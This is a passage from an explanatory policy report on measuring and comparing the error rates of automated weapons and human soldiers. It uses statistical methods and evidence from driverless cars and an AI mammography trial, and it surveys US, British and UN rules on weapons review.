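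In his order, Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But it found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For about two months they had no access to the central store of test data, which an outside contractor managed. GAO warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not report that any weapon had already failed because of the cuts.

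Many new weapons also never reach the office. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for developing weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Warren's letter quotes GAO's concern that the armed services might be using this and other rapid routes to avoid realistic testing.

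By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, had demanded their return. The reports let outsiders learn how a weapon had done in its trials without relying on the company that built it or the service that wanted to buy it.

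## How much data a claim about rare errors needs

Even a well-run test or a complete log of strikes can support a claim about error rates only if it contains enough cases. Rarer errors take more cases to measure, so proving a weapon is very safe takes far more data than proving it is fairly safe. Researchers studying driverless cars and breast cancer screening have faced the same difficulty and have collected more convincing data than any army has published.

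### A record without errors

Suppose a weapon makes a harmful error in a share p of its engagements, and that these errors are independent of one another. The chance of no errors in n engagements is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon with an error rate of 1 percent would complete 100 engagements without an error 37 percent of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the true rate is lower. It would complete 300 without an error only about 5 percent of the time, so after 300 engagements without an error, a statistician could reject an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

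The same reasoning works for other numbers of engagements. The highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean record is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons whose new operation had not yet gone badly wrong, provided they had performed it more than 30 times. They credit a Canadian statistician, Hanley, who published it in 1983 under the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

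Even if US Army units made no mistakes while engaging 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, the rule of three would show only that their error rate was below 2.4 percent. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights. Showing that a new system does better would take about 61,500 flights without a friendly shootdown, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew during the whole invasion.

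Under this rule, a weapon with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would usually fail to show that its rate was below 1 percent, because it has a 78 percent chance of making at least one error in 300 engagements. A test with one error can still show a rate below 1 percent, but it needs about 475 engagements, and a test with two errors needs about 630. Testers should decide beforehand when they will stop, because extending a test until the results look good makes the weapon seem safer than it is.

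### Comparing two error rates

A standard formula gives the number of engagements needed on each side to tell a human error rate, p₁, from a machine's, p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent level for ruling out chance and 80 percent power. It is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the normal-distribution values for those choices. With 80 percent power, the test detects a real difference of the assumed size four times in five.

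If people err in 1 percent of engagements and a machine in 0.5 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 engagements each for people and the machine. On average, people would make about 47 errors in that many engagements and the machine about 23.

| Human error rate | Machine error rate | Engagements needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 1,100 |
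| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | About 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

To detect that a machine has halved the error rate, researchers need to observe roughly 45 human errors, however rare errors are. If people err a tenth as often, the study has to cover about ten times as many engagements. The size of the improvement matters even more, since showing that a machine is slightly better than people takes far more engagements than showing that it is ten times better.

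The public military record falls well short of most of these numbers. Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 2 to 52 percent, and the 217 strikes in Somalia were too few to show whether a rise in risk was due to chance. The 13,500 American strikes on Iran would have been enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent if commanders had planned half of them without Maven and investigators had checked them all, but Maven supported almost all of them.

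A precise human baseline would reduce the amount of data needed. If researchers already knew that people err in 1 percent of engagements, they would need only about 2,600 machine engagements to detect a machine error rate of 0.5 percent, and no new human ones. Researchers on driverless cars nearly have such a baseline, because police have recorded human crashes over billions of miles.

### Showing that a machine is no worse

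An army may find a machine worth having even if it makes slightly more errors than people, provided it keeps soldiers out of danger or reacts faster. A non-inferiority test checks whether the machine's error rate is close enough to the human rate. The testers set a margin, which is the largest increase in the error rate they would accept. They then calculate a 95 percent interval for the machine's rate minus the human rate, and the machine passes if the whole interval lies below the margin.

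This is much stricter than finding no significant difference, which often means only that the study was small. If people and a machine each make one error in 50 engagements, no test will find a difference, but the machine's true error rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1 percent to almost 11 percent.

The margin largely determines how much data the test needs. If people and the machine both have a true error rate of 1 percent, showing that the machine is no more than half a percentage point worse requires about 6,200 engagements on each side. A margin of two percentage points requires about 390 on each side, but passing that test would only rule out a machine error rate above 3 percent, three times the human rate.

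The margin is easier to judge as a number of attacks. Half a percentage point allows up to 50 additional wrongful attacks in 10,000 engagements, and whoever sets the margin has to say what benefit would justify them. Medical researchers usually choose a margin small enough that a new treatment must keep most of the old treatment's advantage over no treatment. They set it before seeing results so that they can't pick one the data happen to satisfy.

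Heller's condition, that an autonomous weapon must comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do, in effect sets the margin at zero. If this were applied literally as a statistical test, a machine exactly as good as soldiers would almost always fail, however many engagements it had, because the interval would nearly always extend above zero. To pass reliably, the machine would have to be better than soldiers, which is what Arkin asks for.

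### Why military data are worth less than their count

These formulas assume independent engagements and a constant error rate, and military engagements often meet neither condition.

Two copies of a program that receive the same image will usually make the same mistake, whereas two soldiers may read an ambiguous scene differently. In a hypothetical test, a weapon completes 300 engagements without an error in ten raids of 30, each in one place and one kind of weather. If a fault would cause errors in either every engagement in a raid or none of them, the test contains only ten independent trials. A perfect record would then show only that fewer than 26 percent of raids go wrong, not that fewer than 1 percent of engagements do.

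Most real cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent engagements the data are worth with

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of engagements in each raid and r measures how strongly their errors go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With 30 engagements in a raid and a modest r of 0.1, the 300 engagements are worth about 77, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 4 percent.

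People's errors also cluster, as they did among Patriot crews who had all learned to trust the same computer, so researchers should make this correction for both people and automated weapons. Software has one advantage here, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy.

But correcting the software changes the system that the earlier engagements tested. A new screen layout might leave most of the evidence valid, while retraining an image-recognition model could change how it classifies almost any picture. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 engagements without error, 300 under each of ten software versions. That record supports an error rate below 0.1 percent if the versions behave alike, but only below 1 percent for the latest version if each is in effect a new weapon. In 2018, CNA expected that traditional weapons testing would not suit autonomous systems that adapt over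 time.

Running each new version on recordings of old engagements recovers some of the lost evidence, but only for the situations in the recordings. Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual rise in errors. If testers accept updates with error rates up to half a percentage point higher than the previous version's, four updates could raise the error rate from 1 percent to 3 percent.

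Opponents can also raise the error rate on purpose. Fighters who learn that a weapon never attacks ambulances may start travelling in them. If programmers then make the software more likely to classify ambulances as targets, real patients will be in more danger than earlier tests indicated. Such tricks can fool soldiers too, but some soldiers may see through them sooner than others. A trick that works on one copy of a program may work on every copy until the next update. Collecting more data from before opponents changed their tactics won't show how often the weapon errs afterwards.

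### Driverless cars from 2015 to 2026

An early comparison found that driverless cars had more crashes per mile than human drivers. Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, nearly all driven by Google's test cars. That was 9.1 crashes per million miles, against 1.9 for American drivers in general. But companies testing driverless cars in California had to report every crash, while ordinary drivers leave many minor ones unreported. Correcting for unreported crashes raised the human rate to 4.1, which made the driverless rate just over twice the human rate instead of almost five times.

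The 95 percent intervals for the crash rates overlapped slightly, at 4.5 to 16.3 for the driverless cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for people. Schoettle and Sivak therefore did not rule out that driverless cars were safer. This was a little too cautious, because intervals can overlap even when chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. A fleet with the human rate of 4.1 would have had 11 or more crashes over that distance only about one time in 75.

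A better reason for doubt was that the crashes may not have been comparable. Other drivers were at fault in all 11, and in eight of them the driverless car was stopped or moving at 5 miles an hour or less. In 2017 Teoh and Kidd studied Google's cars again but counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police. They found that the cars' crash rate was 64 percent lower than human drivers'.

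CNA repeated the uncorrected figure of five times in a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons. Whichever figure is right, CNA gave good advice when it argued in that paper that a weapon should do more than the law requires to avoid mistaken attacks, just as a car should avoid crashes that would be someone else's fault.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to prove they were safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their result that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 275 million figure follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve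 and a half years to cover that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20 percent improvement over people would take 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars' safety before they went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It says this isn't enough to compare deaths, so it compares more common events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) had already pointed out that researchers need fewer miles to compare minor crashes because they happen much more often than severe ones.

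| Crashes that caused | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| An airbag to deploy in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo has begun to express its results as crashes avoided. The 841 in the headline counts avoided crashes in which somebody was hurt, not individual injuries.

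### How Waymo matches its cars with human drivers

Waymo calculates its human baseline from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human rate to include them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

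The company also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, both for human drivers and for its own cars. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and hits a car outside its fleet has had one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous, although it and the two human-driven cars each crashed once in 100 miles.

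*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the main result. Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 driverless-car crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Only 22 percent met this test, even counting doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent).

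Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain some of this difference. Results for rare types of crash are also uncertain. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists slightly more often than human-driven cars did, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anything from about 60 percent lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

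None of Waymo's cars was in a fatal crash in this study, but that is very weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from the human figures too, so the comparison is fair, but it does not measure how safe the cars would be there. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty.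 The similar reduction in airbag crashes makes this a fairly good answer.

Critics also object that the human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA calls this standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average driver doesn't make a car safe, but consider the average a legitimate measure of how people actually drive. To compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles such people drive, and nobody has that figure. Choosing between poorly trained and well-trained soldiers as the baseline for a weapon raises the same issue.

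Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are either. In San Francisco, driverless cars from its rival Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). In 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. Most companies publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but can't show how often any company's cars crash. Similarly, the share of civilian casualties that came from misidentification can't show how often misidentification happens.

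### The Swedish mammography trial

However carefully Waymo matches its miles, its cars and human drivers may differ in ways nobody measured. For example, the company can't adjust the human figures for time of day. Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide which cases get the new method, so other differences between the groups tend to even out.

Gommers and colleagues published a trial of this kind, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, in January 2026. They randomly assigned the screening images of about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each image. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer, sent most images to one radiologist and those with the highest estimated risk to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

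Radiologists using the software found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent under the standard procedure, without raising more false alarms. The software also cut their reading work by 44 percent in interim results, according to ecancer, a medical news service.

The trial mainly tested whether screening with the software was non-inferior on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a fall of 12 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the software narrowly met the researchers' preset margin of 20 percent more.

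The trial could not establish that the software reduced interval cancers, because its results were also consistent with an increase. Detecting a 12 percent reduction with the usual statistical power would take more than half a million women in each group. Even a very large trial can therefore be too small to prove a modest improvement in a rare outcome.

### What carries over to weapons

The software in the Swedish trial left the decision to people, as a military decision-support system does. The researchers compared two complete ways of working, so the results would have included the effects of any automation bias among the radiologists. Armies could compare complete targeting procedures in the same way.

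Researchers could also study more common events, as Waymo has. When a crew rejects a computer's wrong identification, it prevents a harmful error, but the computer's mistake is still evidence about the system. Such mistakes should be far more common than wrongful attacks, so researchers could collect enough of them for a comparison sooner. They would still need to check that fewer identification mistakes lead to fewer wrongful attacks, since crews may become less careful as the computer improves.

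Errors are harder to find in war. The Swedish researchers could follow up both groups of women in the same way, and companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the American government, but investigators may never visit the site of an airstrike. Unless errors by automated weapons and by people are investigated equally thoroughly, a larger sample would only make a biased comparison look more precise.

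Researchers can randomly assign some military decisions to machines or people, but less freely than in medical screening. Both groups in the Swedish screening trial received care that doctors considered acceptable, but people living near a military target have not agreed to take part in an experiment. A commander under missile attack also can't let chance decide whether a machine or a crew responds.

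When there is more time, an army could randomly choose which proposed strikes get an additional human review. If every strike still went through the usual checks, the extra review could only add protection. The army could also record software's recommendations but hide them until people have decided. That would show where the recommendations differ from people's decisions, but not always which was correct, particularly when people chose not to attack and nobody later learned who was there. A test on recorded scenes avoids this problem because the testers know the answers.

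The greatest difference between the evidence on self-driving cars and on automated weapons may be the amount and stability of the data. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, mostly in the same few cities. Armies use many weapons only a few times, and the next war may involve different terrain, enemies and software. With perhaps a thousand comparable engagements by machines and a thousand by people, an army could show that a machine had cut a 1 percent error rate to 0.1 percent. If the army expects the machine to cut errors by only a fifth, it will probably never gather enough combat data to prove the improvement.

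## What the rules require and what evidence to ask for

An army doesn't have to prove that an automated weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers before using it. American policy, treaty law, British policy and the latest public United Nations draft all call for checking beforehand that the weapon works as its commanders intend and that they can use it lawfully. None requires a comparison with people doing the same task.

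### The American directive

The most detailed of these policies is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or groups of targets an operator has selected. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers must check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The results should give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected, seldom fail, and keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon is changed later, testers must check that its safety features still work.

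Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. They consider the design, the test results, the training of operators and a legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against missiles and other objects. In urgent cases the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

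A weapon could pass all this despite making more mistakes than soldiers, if the reviewers thought its failures were rare enough, or fail despite making fewer.

Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends partly on how the military plans to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. Used that way, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review. Project Maven's software probably doesn't need it either, because people formally approve the targets it recommends. The strictest American check therefore does not seem to cover the software that supported almost all the strikes on Iran.

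Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Trump administration has a different complaint, and in mid-2026 a presidential memorandum on speeding up military AI ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

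Congress may also put parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would legally require the review process and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

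Two other parts of the Senate draft would help measure error rates. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Congress could then estimate how often the machines go wrong by comparing the number of errors in the reports with the number of target choices in the records. But the draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, includes no matching count for soldiers, and it still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

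### Article 36 and British policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

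A legal review doesn't require a comparison with human soldiers either. The reviewers ask whether forces can direct the weapon at lawful targets and limit its effects in the expected setting. If so, the weapon may pass even if soldiers would make fewer mistakes there. Otherwise it would fail, even if it had made fewer mistakes than soldiers elsewhere. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what performance data the reviewers saw. However, Article 36 doesn't prevent reviewers from requesting a comparison, and they need much of the same test data for the review itself.

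Britain has joined the protocol and carries out these reviews. The Ministry of Defence's wider policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could provide that involvement by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting limits on it beforehand. A 2024 directive on dependable AI adds rules on testing and accountability. British policy doesn't require a weapon to have a lower error rate than people before the military fields it.

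### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on what an agreement might contain. The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

*Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), shows the group's progress as of December 2025. It would prohibit using such a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states should train operators, take measures against automation bias, and test weapons, including in realistic simulations. They should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon finds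 and attacks targets. The draft contains no comparison with human performance.

Stop Killer Robots wanted the experts to delete the word "significant" from the provision on changes, because the word could let states interpret the duty too loosely. This concern is reasonable for software, since even an update that its developer considers minor can change a model's errors.

The final report may be weaker than the December draft. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria still wanted the text to become the basis for treaty negotiations. Britain and China welcomed the report and supported further work under the convention.

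The states met again in November to decide what to do next. Halfway through the conference, 98 of them supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that they had not agreed to start negotiating at once.

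| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What a weapon has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with an update ordered | Realistic tests, and senior review for some weapons |
| Senate draft | Approved by a committee in June | Similar tests, plus records of targeting and incidents |
| Article 36 | Binding on parties to the protocol | Existing international law |
| British policy | National policy | Human involvement suited to the situation |
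| UN experts' elements | No treaty, talks until 2028 | Existing law, testing and human control |

### Who has to prove what

Simpson and Müller hold that using autonomous weapons is permissible if the weapons put non-combatants at lower risk than human soldiers would. They also think the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and build them. Their condition for using the weapons concerns how a war distributes risk, so a lower average may not satisfy it. For example, a machine could halve civilian deaths overall but be twice as likely as soldiers to shoot people carrying farm tools. Farmers would then bear more risk so that others could be safer. Since Simpson and Müller reject simply adding up harms across people, testers applying their condition should report errors separately for groups that the software might confuse with fighters.

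Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, who recommended comparing rates of mistaken attacks in his 2018 paper for CNA, argues that using autonomous weapons might count as one of these precautions if they had a lower rate of such attacks. A state that proved its safety claim could then have a duty to use the weapon, as well as permission.

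That duty would have limits. A commander can only use a weapon that is available, and a weapon with a low error rate at sea may not have one in a village. The commander would also have to consider other precautions, such as waiting for better information or sending well-trained soldiers. Article 57 would also be a reason to send soldiers instead of a machine if the machine made more mistakes than soldiers who could do the same job.

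Lewis (2018) thinks diplomats should concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks, and he doubts that human control over the final decision to fire will do enough. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, he recalls that a new head of the oil company BP made safety his priority and required employees to put lids on their coffee cups when walking. Three years later, the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis suspects that debates about military AI similarly focus on the wrong dangers. He may be right that human control does too little when a hurried operator approves everything. But armies can measure whether human approval prevents mistakes, for instance by comparing Patriot batteries that require consent with batteries in automatic mode.

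Others want human control, or bans on some autonomous weapons, even if machines turn out to make fewer mistakes than people. Austria told the September meeting that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. Accountability is another reason for such limits, since nobody can put a machine on trial.

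Heller and Arkin accept error rates or legal compliance as the test but want the weapon's supporters to prove their case first. Russia places the burden of proof on the critics. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also said, without giving figures, that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm.

The fairest rule is probably that whoever makes a claim about error rates should support it. A government that wants a weapon because it is fast, or because it keeps soldiers out of danger, has to show that it can use the weapon lawfully, but not that the weapon is safer for civilians than soldiers are. If it tells the public that the weapon will save civilians, it needs evidence. A critic who says the weapon will kill more civilians needs evidence too, although usually only the government will have the records.

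### People were never held to this standard

Advocates of automated weapons can object that armies send soldiers into battle without measuring how often they shoot the wrong person. Much of the public evidence on human errors consists of totals and a few investigated incidents. Demanding a proven error rate from machines alone would favour current practice, even where it is poor.

This objection is right that the human data are missing, and the remedy is to collect them. A government that skips the comparison because there is no human baseline can't then claim that its machine would do better. The comparison also doesn't require the machine to be perfect. If soldiers wrongly attack people in 5 percent of cases on a realistic test, a machine that does so in 3 percent has done better, though 3 percent may still be too many.

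Testing software more thoroughly than any one soldier before fielding it also makes practical sense, because a fault in a program may affect every weapon that runs it, all on the same day, whereas a soldier with poor judgement affects one unit.

### Delay costs lives

If machines are safer, then during every month of testing, soldiers make mistakes that machines would have avoided. For example, a hypothetical army carries out 1,000 strikes a month, and people choose the wrong target in 1 percent of them, or ten strikes. A machine that halved the rate would prevent five wrong strikes a month, so a year's delay would mean 60 more wrong strikes.

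But the army doesn't yet know that the machine is better. If the machine doubled the error rate instead, fielding it for a year would add 120 wrong strikes. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and the army thinks them equally likely. Fielding the machine at once would then add an average of 2.5 wrong strikes a month. It would reduce the expected number only if the machine had more than a two-in-three chance of being better.

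The delay argument is strongest where people can't do the job, such as when a missile will arrive before a crew can react. It is much weaker where an army could reduce mistakes now by improving its training and procedures, as American forces did in Afghanistan.

Complete proof before fielding a weapon is too much to ask, because no test reproduces a war exactly and nobody can measure a combat error rate without some use in combat. Driverless taxi companies started in a few places and expanded as the evidence grew. CNA proposes a similar approach for weapons, called "crawl-walk-run". Armies would begin with missions where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as underwater operations and air defence, and apply what they learned before trying harder ones. That would reduce the harm caused by delay, and the people most likely to be misidentified would not be the first put at risk.

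### Secrecy rules out publication

Armies have good reasons to hide some test results. An enemy that learned a program misses tanks in snow or mistakes a certain kind of truck for a launcher could exploit the weakness. Companies also want to protect their designs. The UN experts' December draft encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews but allows for both concerns.

Publishing an error rate reveals much less to an enemy than publishing a list of weaknesses. The US Army has published the number of Patriot engagements in 2003 and acknowledged that Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, and the Pentagon reports civilian deaths to Congress. A government could publish its definition of an error, the number of engagements, the number of errors and how thoroughly it investigated, while keeping the details of the software secret. If the number of engagements is sensitive,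 it could publish that number a year late.

Inspectors with security clearances could check the rest if they had access to the original records and were free to report that a public claim is wrong. Their findings would be less convincing than open data, particularly when the Pentagon has cut its testing staff and taken old test reports off its website. If some rates must still stay secret, the government should stop citing them in public, because nobody else can tell whether they are true.

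Lewis also warns that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque even within the military, as in "signature strikes", in which American forces attacked people because of their behaviour without knowing who they were. If officers can't reconstruct why the software chose someone, they will struggle to decide afterwards whether it was a mistake.

### A graded standard of evidence

No government or treaty has adopted the standard below. It is this report's synthesis, drawing on published proposals and rules where they exist. Each kind of evidence lets a government make a somewhat stronger claim if the results are favourable.

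| Evidence | Closest published proposal or rule | What a government could then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of error and exposure, fixed in advance | CNA's comparison of mistaken attacks | Nothing yet |
| A measured human baseline | Bo's call for statistics on human errors | People make this many mistakes at the task |
| Side-by-side tests on the same cases | Pierson's checks across sensors and conditions | The software recognises these targets better than people |
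| Trials with ordinary crews | Hawley's tests of crew and weapon together | Crews make fewer mistakes with the software in trials |
| Limited fielding with logs | CNA's "crawl-walk-run" and the Senate draft's records | Early results in easier missions are good |
| Independent counting of harm | The UN draft's investigations, though these are internal | Forces make fewer mistakes with it in this kind of operation |
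| Retesting after updates | Directive 3000.09 and the UN draft | The claim still holds for the current version |

Several published proposals don't require all the information needed to compare automated weapons with people. The Senate draft would preserve the reasons for choosing a target, but researchers also need to know which attacks did not involve the software. The log should therefore cover every attack in the chosen area and record the software's role, the software version, the firing mode and any recommendation that a person rejected.

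The UN draft would have states investigate incidents that may have broken the law. These investigations would miss mistakes that were lawful, so investigators should also check a random sample of attacks by machines and by people. The investigators shouldn't report to the commander who ordered the attack or the company that sold the software.

How much of this evidence an army needs before first use depends on the harm a mistake would do and the alternative to using the weapon. Where people have no time to act and civilians are rarely present, good tests and crew trials could justify limited deployment. Where a mistake would kill a civilian and soldiers could safely wait, the army should have a measured human error rate and strong evidence that the machine's is lower before any live use. People who object to machines choosing human targets at all might still reject a machine that met this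 standard.

### Defending a ship from missiles

A radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 900. A crew deciding by hand may have time to stop the slower missile but not the faster one, so the case for an automatic mode doesn't depend on machines having better judgement.

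The navy should count wrongful shots at aircraft separately from missiles that get through. For wrongful shots, it could measure exposure as the number of times a friendly or civilian aircraft passes within range. For missiles that get through, it would use the number of incoming missiles the ship was supposed to stop.

How readily a ship should fire depends on who else is nearby. If p is the chance that an object really is a missile, then firing saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

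p > lives lost by firing wrongly ÷ (lives lost by firing wrongly + lives lost by not firing at a missile)

Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 30 sailors. If the object might instead be a navy jet with two people aboard, firing is worthwhile once the probability that it is a missile exceeds 2 ÷ 32, or about 6 percent. If it might be an airliner carrying 200, that probability has to exceed 200 ÷ 230, or about 87 percent. The calculation assumes that the ship never misses and that every life counts equally. Since the law gives civilians more protection than sailors, the real threshold near an airliner should be higher. A setting that makes sense far out at sea could therefore be reckless beneath an airline route.

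Ships could collect much of the evidence without firing if the navy disconnected the automatic mode from the launchers and recorded what the system would have attacked. If friendly aircraft passed a ship 100 times a day, there would be 30,000 passes in 300 days. If the system would have fired at none of them, the rule of three would put its rate of wrongful shots below 1 in 10,000 passes, assuming the passes were independent.

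Results for different aircraft wouldn't be fully independent, because one fault, such as the software problem behind the Gettysburg's failed identification equipment, can affect every aircraft. Testers should therefore include aircraft with dead transponders, false radar tracks and broken links. They should replay the same recordings to ordinary crews deciding by hand and to crews supervising the automatic mode, after long quiet watches as well as during busy attacks. That would give the human baseline Patriot never had. Firing at target drones would help measure how many missiles get through, although there will be far fewer of those tests.

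If crews using the automatic mode fired no more wrongful shots and let fewer missiles through, the navy could reasonably start using it during missile attacks in areas closed to civilian aircraft. Directive 3000.09 would require less, since it exempts supervised defence of crewed ships from senior review. Independent investigators would find most wrongful shots fairly easily, because people notice when an aircraft is missing. The investigators should record equipment faults separately from the captain's responsibility, and the navy should replay its recordings after each software update.

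### Selecting people in a city

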